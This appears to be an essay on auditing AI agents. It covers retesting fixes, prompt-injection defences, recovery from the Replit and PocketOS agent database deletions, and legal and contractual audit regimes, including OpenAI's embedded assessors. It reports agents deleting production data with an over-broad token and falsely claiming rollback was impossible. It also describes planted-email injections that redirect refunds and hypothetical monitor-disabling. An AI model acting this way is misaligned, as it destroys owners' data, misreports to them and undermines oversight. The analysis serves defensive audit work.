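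Another fix limited how long an attacker could use an old version of the server software with known flaws. Originally there was no limit. Meta set an expiry period of 90 days, and NCC Group marked the finding as fixed. Trail of Bits later recorded a period of three weeks for the main server software and recommended shortening such periods further where possible.

Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days on its fix reviews, about a twelfth of the time it spent on the audit, and looked only at specific parts of the code and configuration. This is reasonable for checking known flaws, but it leaves a greater chance of missing a new flaw that a repair has introduced elsewhere. Both firms also note that Meta was still developing the service, so the status they gave each fix applies to the version they examined.

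A summary can make repairs look more complete than they were. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) opens by mentioning several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, "all of which Meta has patched". It later reports that Meta resolved 16 issues, partly addressed four and deliberately left eight unresolved. Two high-severity findings were still partly open, which the opening does not mention.

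### Repairs that leave permitted work intact

When retesting, the auditors should also test ordinary requests, including a large refund that a supervisor has properly approved, and compare the results from before and after the repair.

A defence that reduces attacks can also make an agent much less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's use of tools from outside the model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and one hand-written adaptive attack did not raise the rate. But the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent in workplace messaging and from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent in office work. No attack on the office tasks had succeeded even without Progent, so the agent completed about half as many of them for no measured gain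 in security. The defence also required about 15 times as many calls to the model. The researchers used a relatively weak model, and the drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a stronger one.

Meta declined some changes to Private Processing for similar reasons. It kept a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a known low-severity flaw, because the latest version made the service much slower and Meta knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw. Trail of Bits recorded the finding as partly resolved. NCC Group marked as fixed a finding about stronger operating system protection, although Meta left out settings that would have slowed the system substantially for little benefit. Both of Meta's decisions seem reasonable, and readers can judge them because the auditors recorded what Meta left out.

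### Should auditors answer for the owner's repairs?

Auditors should arguably be judged partly by what happens after they report, because the clarity of their descriptions and the practicality of their recommendations affect the outcome. They can also offer a retest, which payment-card rules already require for some systems.

Scoring auditors by the share of findings the owner fixes would give them a reason to leave out findings the owner might not fix and to mark doubtful repairs as complete. Meta fully fixed 76 per cent of NCC Group's findings (16 of 21) but only 57 per cent of Trail of Bits' (16 of 28). This does not make NCC Group the better auditor. If Trail of Bits had left out the eight findings that Meta chose not to address, its share would have risen to 80 per cent, but readers would have known less about the service.

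Brave had even less control over Comet than a hired auditor would have, since Perplexity was a competitor, not a client. Brave could retest the browser, send more details and announce a publication date. Two days after Brave announced the date, the flaw appeared to be fixed. The announcement may have helped, although Perplexity may have been about to release the fix anyway. Retesting after publication was also useful, because it corrected Brave's earlier result.

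It is fairer to judge auditors by the work they control: whether their report lets engineers reproduce the failure, whether they ask for a retest, and whether they record incomplete repairs honestly. If the retailer refuses a retest, the auditors can write that it has announced a fix but that nobody independent has confirmed it. The retailer is responsible for making the repair or explaining why it hasn't.

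An owner may have good reasons to accept a risk, especially when a repair is expensive and the possible harm is small, but others may bear some of the loss. If Meta accepts a small risk to the privacy of WhatsApp messages, for example, its users bear part of it. They can take that risk into account only if Meta lets the auditors publish the unfixed problems, as it did here, along with its reasons for not fixing them.

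## Testing recovery: the Replit and PocketOS database deletions

Even a careful retest covers only the flaws that someone has found. An owner who gives an agent real authority also needs to know how soon staff can stop it after it does damage, how much they can restore and what they cannot undo. In 2025 and 2026, two coding agents deleted live databases, and the people affected knew very little about recovery until they needed it.

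### The rollback that Replit's agent ruled out

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had spent nine days building an app with the agent. (ROGUE-AI later rebuilt this incident.) SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to posts by Lemkin that LatestLY quotes, the agent then told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function could not restore databases.

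Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself, but a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both accounts may describe the same event, since Lemkin used Replit's rollback function. Neither Fortune nor SaaStr states how long the rollback took or how much recent work it undid.

He could have known about the function beforehand. Two months earlier, Replit (2025) had announced new ways to preview and return to checkpoints, which are saved versions of an app. Neon, whose database technology Replit used for this, explained that each checkpoint contained both code and data. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as also reverting database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its confident answer was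 unreliable.

Still, the guide might have left a careful reader unsure whether rollback would restore live data, which was what Lemkin had lost, because it described rollback as affecting the "entire development environment". The rollback helped him because Replit then kept development and live data in a single database, which he had not realised. Trying a rollback on a few invented records would have shown in advance whether it restored live data.

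A recovery test, like any other audit result, goes out of date when the system changes. Replit has since separated the development and production databases. Replit's *Data recovery* describes checkpoint rollback for the development database and point-in-time restore for the production database. A rollback now leaves the development database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and Replit states that a rollback does not automatically restore the production database. A customer who repeated the steps that worked for Lemkin could therefore find that the live data was still missing.

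### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, three days to recover

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to Friday, 24 April 2026. The most detailed account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

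The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, it found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of live data. A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be deleted with it.

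Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its staff were reconstructing newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were.

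On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Railway also says the customer has all its data back. The full recovery therefore took about three days.

It is less clear which copy the data came from. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so Crane had concluded they were gone. But Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. He does not say whether the restored data came from those copies or from the hidden backups.

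### What a search for flaws would have missed

An audit limited to finding flaws might have prevented both deletions. At Replit, auditors could have reported that the agent had access to live data while Lemkin was still developing the app. At PocketOS, they could have found the token, which had far more authority than its purpose required. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make it obvious which one to choose, but Crane believed that every token had full authority. In either case, the auditors would have recommended replacing this token.

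The same audit would have revealed much less about recovery. Lemkin had a working rollback but believed the agent's claim that he did not. Crane's backups were useless when he needed them, and he did not know that his provider, Railway, had other copies. Auditors who read Railway's documentation could have warned him about the backups, but they could not have learned from it how long Railway would take to find and restore another copy, which Railway itself could not say while the database was missing.

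Even a recovery test could have misled PocketOS if it didn't delete data the way the agent did. Railway's web dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. An auditor who deleted a test volume from the dashboard and restored it could truthfully have reported a successful recovery. To learn what an agent could do, the auditor would have had to delete the volume through the API, using the same kind of token as the agent.

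Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour period now also applies to deletions made through the API. A later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, suggests that the delay is working but that customers may not know about it. A customer, meirelon, reported that deletions had no effect and repeated them several times because the volumes remained visible. Railway explained that the volumes would be deleted after the 48 hours and that it had emailed a link to restore them.

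### Recovery time and recovery point

Organisations usually set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable time between a disruption and the return of service. The recovery point objective is the largest acceptable loss of recent data, measured in time. If the recovery point objective is one hour, staff must be able to restore the data as it stood no more than an hour before the disruption.

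The two measures may give very different results. A little over 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had partly restored service, but with data three months old. Two days later it apparently had all its data. For an owner who could tolerate a day's outage but not the loss of a day's bookings, the recovery would have missed only the data-loss target on Saturday.

Backup frequency limits how recent the recovery point can be. With hourly backups, a deletion just before the next backup permanently destroys nearly an hour of records, and if one backup fails, the loss can approach two hours.

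The age of the oldest backup matters too, because damage may go unnoticed for days. Replit keeps seven days of history for production databases on its Core plan. If the refund agent had altered card numbers for ten days before anyone noticed, a service with seven days of history would have no version from before the damage. The retailer could restore a copy recent enough to meet its recovery point objective, but that copy would contain wrong card numbers.

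### A drill for the refund agent

The retailer can measure both results in a drill. Its auditors use a copy of the agent, invented orders and test payment accounts. They add one order every ten minutes as a marker. After the restore, the newest surviving marker shows how much data the retailer lost, even if the backup's label gives a different time.

In the drill, the agent follows a planted email, sends three €900 refunds to a stranger's card and then deletes the order records at 11:30. The last usable backup dates from 09:00. The retailer has set a recovery time objective of two hours and a recovery point objective of one hour. The results might look like this:

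| Step | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's payment key | Payment service refuses the key within 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Stop queued actions | No queued refund leaves after that | Two left |
| Restore the order records | Service returns within 2 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Limit the loss of data | At most 1 hour of records lost | 2 hours 30 minutes lost |
| Reconcile payments | Staff account for every refund since the backup within 24 hours | All 32 in 5 hours; €900 not recovered |

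The retailer missed three of its five targets, but the drill succeeded as a test because each miss leads to a specific fix. The two queued refunds still went out because a separate program sends them with its own key, and nobody had thought to revoke it. More frequent backups would reduce data loss, and the staff can look for the step that delayed the restoration.

After restoring the database, staff still have to reconcile it with the payment service, a step that is easy to forget because the restore seems to complete the job. The restored records show the orders as they were at 09:00, but the payment service has since sent 30 refunds, plus the two from the queue. If the agent restarts at 14:10, it will find customers who still seem to be waiting for money and may pay them again. Staff do not finish matching payments to orders until 16:30, so the software should block refunds on the affected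 orders until then. PocketOS had a similar problem when its payment system went on billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks, though the later recovery may have shortened it.

The result also depends on when the agent stops. Jarmak describes recovery tests that stop a worker process at five points, from before it starts the work to after it records the work as complete. For a refund, the most awkward point is after the money leaves but before the agent records the payment. A replacement agent should then retry with the same identification number, so that the payment service can recognise the refund and return the earlier result instead of paying twice. The auditors can stop the test agent at this point and count the refunds in the ledger.

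One successful drill is limited evidence, however. By the formula for clean results, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent after ten independent successful drills. Drills on weekday mornings are also weak evidence of how recovery would go on a Friday afternoon, when PocketOS lost its data and the people who could help may have been about to leave.

### What a restart can leave behind

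Conventional software also needs backups, but agents add complications that restoring a database does not resolve, some of which involve credentials. Stopping an agent does not revoke the access it was given, and another program that found the file containing the PocketOS token could have used it too. The auditors therefore need a list of every key the agent could read, including any its owner did not give it. After revocation, they can send requests directly to the payment service, as in a live-boundary test, to confirm that it rejects the old key and accepts the new one.

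A copy of the agent may also keep working because it hasn't received notice of the change. Jarmak proposes numbering each period of authority and having the target system reject requests with an old number. The payment service has to make this check, because the old copy would still treat its own requests as valid.

Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure may pass its test while relying on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the recovery path. If the retailer's staff restore backups with an account that the agent can also use, an attacker who takes over the agent could delete the backups first. The drill should include an attempt to delete a disposable copy of the backups with the agent's credentials.

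Restoring a backup can also restore an attacker's instruction if it was saved in the agent's memory, where many agents store notes or past conversations for later use. Suppose a planted email on Monday leads the refund agent to save the note "this customer's refunds go to the new card". The retailer discovers the fraud on Thursday and restores Wednesday's backup, which brings back the note along with the orders. Replit's original rollback restored the agent's conversation context as well as the database, so the checkpoint the user chose would have determined whether the rollback removed or revived such an instruction.

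Sunday's backup would not contain the note, but it would lack three more days of legitimate orders. The retailer would do better to restore orders and memory separately. Jarmak proposes keeping a record of what the agent received that cannot be changed, and building the agent's memory from that record with the source of each item attached. Staff could then rebuild the memory without the planted email. They would also have to remove the email from the inbox, or the restarted agent might read it and save the note again.

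To test this, the auditors can plant a harmless instruction, such as one to add an unusual word to every reply, and check the agent's replies for that word after the restoration. They need to send several emails, as in a retest after a fix, because the agent may not follow the instruction every time.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Restoring a backup can't undo some kinds of damage. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer can revoke every key and restore every record, but the recipient will still have the address. The retailer can only compensate for the leak by asking the recipient to delete the message, telling the affected customer and watching for misuse. A refund to a stranger can be reversed only if the bank returns the money. The drill report should therefore separate what the staff restored from what they only compensated for. In the example,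 the test bank returned two of the three forbidden refunds, and the remaining €900 counts as a loss even though staff accounted for it within the target.

The practical choice is to prevent or delay these actions. The retailer might hold every outgoing refund above €200 for an hour, which would give staff time to cancel it. Railway's 48-hour period works the same way for deletions. But these delays make customers wait longer for their money and keep unwanted data on the server longer.

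A delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Crane noticed the deletion almost immediately, so 48 hours would have been enough. But if an agent deletes a little-used database at 18:00 on a Friday and staff return at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data may be gone. The drill should therefore measure time from the harmful action and leave staff to discover it. It should also check whether the agent can shorten the delay or dismiss the warning, for instance because the restoration link goes to an inbox it manages.

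### Does recovery belong in a security audit?

A security team could reasonably object that recovery is the job of operations staff, who already maintain backups and would have to prepare for floods and broken disks even if nobody attacked the system. Auditors who spend two days on a restoration have two fewer days to look for attack paths, and the client may get mediocre work on both.

The division is less clear when an attacker can reach the backups or leave an instruction in the agent's memory. A routine restoration after a disk failure would test neither case. Recovery also affects how serious a finding is. The PocketOS token would have been dangerous even with an undo period, but that period could have reduced a weekend of emergency work to a few minutes of inconvenience. An auditor who doesn't know whether such a period exists cannot estimate the harm well.

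A sensible compromise is for operations staff to run the general restoration and give the auditors the record. The auditors then test the parts that depend on an attacker: revoking keys, stopping queued actions, protecting the backups and cleaning the memory. If the retailer has no record of a restoration, the auditors can report that as a gap without running one themselves.

Some advice on agents already addresses recovery. SaaStr recommends backup and recovery procedures that someone has verified independently of the AI. Crane wants providers to publish how quickly they will recover data. TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mondoo, asks for rollback instructions in every plan for an agent's changes. These instructions would help staff act quickly, but a plan can include them without anyone having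 tried them. Jarmak goes further and treats recovery as something to measure. Engineers state a claim, then deliberately cause a failure to test it.

Published investigations of AI incidents do not always cover recovery. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, for example, did not cover the planned repairs. OpenAI's 35-second figure for Control Room is for stopping an agent and does not include restoring what the agent damaged.

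### Drilling without causing the disaster

A recovery drill on a live system can cause the data loss it is meant to prevent, so nobody should delete the retailer's real orders to test the backup. It is safer to restore the real backup into a separate database and compare the result with the live records, which stay untouched.

A restored copy may contain queued refunds and unsent emails. If it can still reach the payment service and the mail server, it may send them to real customers, so the staff should disconnect it from both before starting it.

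A copy can also make recovery look faster than it would be. If a test database with a tenth of the real orders takes 12 minutes to restore, the full one might take about two hours, which would use up the retailer's whole recovery time objective before anyone had revoked a key. Restoring a full-sized backup avoids this error. The copy may also lack old programs that still hold the agent's key, so the retailer eventually has to test revocation on the production system. It can replace the key at a quiet hour, with a supervisor ready to issue refunds by hand, and see which programs stop working.

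The retailer cannot rehearse every part of a recovery alone. PocketOS could not test Railway's off-site copies without Railway's help, and most companies depend on a provider in the same way. They can at least delete a disposable test volume, ask the provider to recover it and record how long the provider takes to answer.

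## What laws and contracts ask auditors to deliver

Recovery drills and retests cost money, and many system owners will pay only for what a law or contract requires them to show. Some rules require evidence that testers attacked the system and that the repairs worked. A company can satisfy other rules by showing that it followed its own procedures, even if nobody has tried to break the system.

### Illinois and California

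Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to undergo an independent audit every year starting in 2028. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

Whether an annual audit involves any attack depends on what the auditor has to determine. Documents and interviews may be enough to establish whether the developer followed its own framework. For example, a framework might promise that staff will test every model's resistance to prompt injection before release. The auditor asks for the test report, sees that its date precedes the release and records that the developer complied. That finding is correct even if the test consisted of a dozen outdated attacks.

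A more demanding framework would make the same audit more informative. If the developer had promised that an outside team would attack each model and repeat the successful attacks after every repair, the auditor could at least check whether this had happened. But when a law lets developers write their own frameworks, they decide how much such an audit can prove. An annual schedule helps somewhat because next year's auditor can ask what the developer did about this year's findings, though the developer might have closed the ticket without retesting.

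Under the early 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Each organisation would first submit a plan explaining how it would audit developers and deal with particular dangers, including cybersecurity threats. It would report every year to the attorney general and the legislature, including on the remedies it had prescribed and whether developers had carried them out.

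Under that version, the amount of testing would depend on the plan. The attorney general could insist on attacks by skilled testers or accept a plan based mainly on reviews of the developer's practices. The duty to report on remedies would help the state see when a recommendation is ignored, but a certifier could call a remedy complete without repeating the attack. Developers would also have a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, since any certifier would give them the same legal defence.

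Under the 2025 version of AB 1405, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out an AI audit that state law requires, and anyone could report an enrolled auditor's misconduct to the agency. This would help a client check who an auditor is, but the bill sets no minimum for what the auditor must test. Someone who only reads policies and never attacks a live system could still enrol. California's legislature often rewrites bills before a final vote, so later versions of either bill may impose different duties.

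### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

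An assessment of controls can take very different forms. For the refund agent, one assessor could read the approval rule, interview the supervisor and look at a sample of approvals, while another could test the limit directly at the payment service. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that chose the first kind would face little legal risk.

### Payment cards: correct the flaw, then test again

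The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data, and mostly binds them through contracts with banks and card companies. Version 4.0.1 requires penetration tests from inside and outside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. The testers may be the business's own employees if they are qualified and organisationally independent of the systems they test. The business must fix the exploitable weaknesses the testers find, in line with its own assessment of the risk, and must repeat the test to verify the fixes.

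A company therefore cannot meet this requirement with a policy document alone. Someone has to attempt an attack, and after the repair, someone has to attack again to check that it worked. The company also has to keep the test and repair results for at least 12 months so a later assessor can compare them.

PCI DSS does not specify how many times to repeat a test on an unpredictable system such as the refund agent, so the retailer's testers would have to choose a number based on the old failure rate.

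PCI DSS is also meant to protect card data, which may be a narrower goal than the retailer wants. A €900 refund to a stranger's card costs the retailer money but doesn't necessarily expose anyone's card number. A tester could meet the requirement by thoroughly examining the network around the payment service, without ever emailing the refund agent.

### Financial firms: an attestation for the test

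The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to the financial sector since January 2025, includes a more demanding test called threat-led penetration testing. The authorities select the firms that must undergo it, normally at least every three years. The testers study which attackers are likely to target the firm, imitate their methods and attack the live systems behind its critical functions. The detailed EU rules require the attack phase to last at least 12 weeks. The largest banks must use external testers, while other firms may use their own staff under certain conditions but need external testers for every third test.

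After the test, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings, a remediation plan, and documents showing that the test followed the rules. In the plan, the firm must analyse the root causes, set priorities and expected completion dates, and state who is responsible for each repair. The authority then issues an attestation that the test met DORA's requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test.

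The attestation shows that a test followed the rules, but it is easy to misread as a certificate of security. A bank whose testers took over every critical system can receive the same attestation as a bank whose testers made no progress. This design is sensible because banks would otherwise have a reason to hire weak testers. However, a customer who learns only that a bank holds an attestation knows that skilled people attacked it, but not what they found.

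The attestation also doesn't prove that the bank has repaired anything, since the authority can issue it once there is an agreed plan. PCI DSS is stricter on this point because it requires a repeat test. DORA's advantage is that a public authority sees the findings and the plan, and can ask the bank about missed deadlines. An AI law could require both a plan that goes to an authority and a new test after each important repair.

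### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

A contract can require more testing than the law does. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

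The assessors are METR and Transluce, along with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what OpenAI agreed with them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds its own terms:

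| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, intermediate versions, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Harmful behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run; in a separate assessment, the monitoring | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
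| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings | OpenAI's internal models and systems, to an extent that neither company has defined |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. An assessor who can examine this stage might see the model learning to hide its mistakes, which a test of the finished model could miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier.

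These agreements call for more than a check of OpenAI's paperwork. Apollo will assess four claims, including that strong tests and attacks do not cause models to undermine their developers' control. METR can design its own experiments within the agreed run. But the terms Transluce lists do not require OpenAI to fix the problems Transluce finds, or to let Transluce test a fix.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and that METR's assessment is less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

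### What OpenAI may withhold

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This promise is useful but would be hard for an outsider to enforce, because a document that embarrasses the company may also contain trade secrets, and OpenAI decides which reason applies.

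Apollo may discuss confidential subjects only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

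Documents are a poor substitute for these conversations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents and no access to people can't get anything done. An auditor could spend weeks searching the records for something an employee might mention in a minute, such as that a safeguard is usually switched off during testing.

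Apollo may not be free to publish what it learns this way. It can use information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo plans two public reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, including evidence for a conclusion.

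Transluce controls the text of its own report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see what the public version leaves out. Transluce has also promised to publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

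### Can an assessor inside the company stay independent?

Working inside a company gives assessors better evidence but may make them more reluctant to criticise it. Chiodo warned Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will come to see employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Their concern applies equally to Anthropic, which proposed embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. Anthropic also kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information.

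Financial ties to a company can threaten an auditor's independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the members of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security problems, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it could also let a company exclude its sharpest critics. Recording each rejection and the reason for it would make this easier to detect.

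Goodfire is closer to a contractor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal is some evidence of independence, and the work may be valuable to OpenAI. But readers should give Goodfire's public statements less weight as an audit than they would give a report from an organisation whose main task is to inform outsiders.

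### The December dispute

The disagreement over Apollo's access became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the assessors had OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff. He added that Apollo could request more, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

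Both descriptions could be accurate. Chen confirmed that he meant OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That run may contain an enormous amount of material and still be only one part of one model's training. The two men disagree mainly about whether that part is enough. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers wrong, so outsiders can't tell how firm the limit is.

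Apollo Research knew beforehand that its access would be limited. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced "scoped rules of access" and called Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. Meinke's complaint is an early sign that this right is useful in practice, because under a stricter confidentiality clause the public might have learned of the problem only from the final report, if at all. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

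### How limited access weakens a conclusion

An assessor with limited access can still prove that something went wrong. Under Zhao's rule for verdicts, one authenticated exception is enough to contradict a claim about every case. If Apollo found one transcript of a model trying to disable a monitor during internal use, it could reject the claim that models had never attempted this, however many other transcripts it hadn't seen.

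To support the same claim, Apollo would need records of all the internal use the claim covers. Records from one run would support only a statement about that run. Likewise, evidence from one stage of training cannot show that training as a whole gave the model no reason to work against its developers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that training has ten stages and that a problem, if there is one, is equally likely to be in any of them. An assessor who examines the right stage finds the problem 80 per cent of the time, and she never raises a false alarm. If she sees only one stage, she has an 8 per cent chance of finding a problem that exists, and a clean result lowers the probability of a problem from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent. If she sees all ten, a clean result lowers it to about 17 per cent. Her skill is the same in both cases, but a clean result from one stage is almost no evidence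 about training as a whole.

Limits on publication affect the reader differently, because the assessor may know much more than she can say. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so its silence about such a model is equally likely whether the results are good or bad. The likelihood ratio that Kaur uses for clean results is therefore 1, and the silence gives readers no reason to change their view of the model. The Safety and Security Committee can draw a stronger conclusion from the same assessment because it receives the full results.

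When evidence is removed from a report but the conclusion stays, readers have to trust the assessor. In October 2026, for instance, METR and Redwood Research published only a broad summary of a 61-page report on OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If assessors are free to state where evidence is missing and which conclusions depended on it, readers can tell which conclusions they can check against the evidence and which they have to take on trust.

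The retailer could face the same problem as a customer of the company that supplies the refund agent. Suppose that company lets auditors examine everything but forbids them to publish results about the payment service. The public report accurately describes how the agent handled 500 emails. The retailer would still not know whether a refund limit exists, and might not notice the omission unless the report mentioned the restriction.

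### The case for checking procedures

Procedural audits are usually cheaper than technical ones, since reading policies and sampling approvals might take a few days, far less than the technical audits of WhatsApp's service took. Two auditors with the same checklist should also reach similar verdicts about a company, while attack success rates are much harder to compare.

A review of procedures can also keep more material confidential than testing does. The Straits Times notes that AI companies worry that evaluators inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. Evaluators also need to keep their test cases secret, because a developer who knows them could prepare a model for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an effective arrangement has to protect both sides, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based methods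 for doing so. If these methods become practical, confidentiality will be a weaker reason to avoid testing.

Some failures are visible only in a company's procedures. Attacking a model cannot show whether staff will stop a run after an alarm, or whether anyone is responsible for revoking a key. Apollo Research similarly argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An auditor can read the records of past alarms and ask who made each decision, which may reveal a weakness that months of attacks would miss.

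The main objection to procedural audits is that a company can follow a weak procedure perfectly. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the Hugging Face incident. An auditor who checked only for that step in June 2026 could have recorded full compliance, even though agents had already reached the internet. Companies may also learn to write policies that will pass almost any procedural audit, such as "We regularly review the refund agent's permissions".

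If every audit had to produce a successful attack or a clean test, auditors might choose easy targets to have something to show, and a small company might be unable to afford enough runs to draw any conclusion about a rare failure. Neither problem justifies omitting cheap, decisive tests, such as direct requests to the payment service.

The retailer could therefore hire auditors to review its procedures every year and to test directly the few controls that protect the most money. The contract would name the requests that the payment service must refuse, require a new test after each repair and give the auditors access to the people who run the service. It would also let the auditors state in the report what they asked to see and did not get. If the supplier of the agent rejects that clause, the retailer will know before the audit begins that the report may leave out what the auditors were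 refused.
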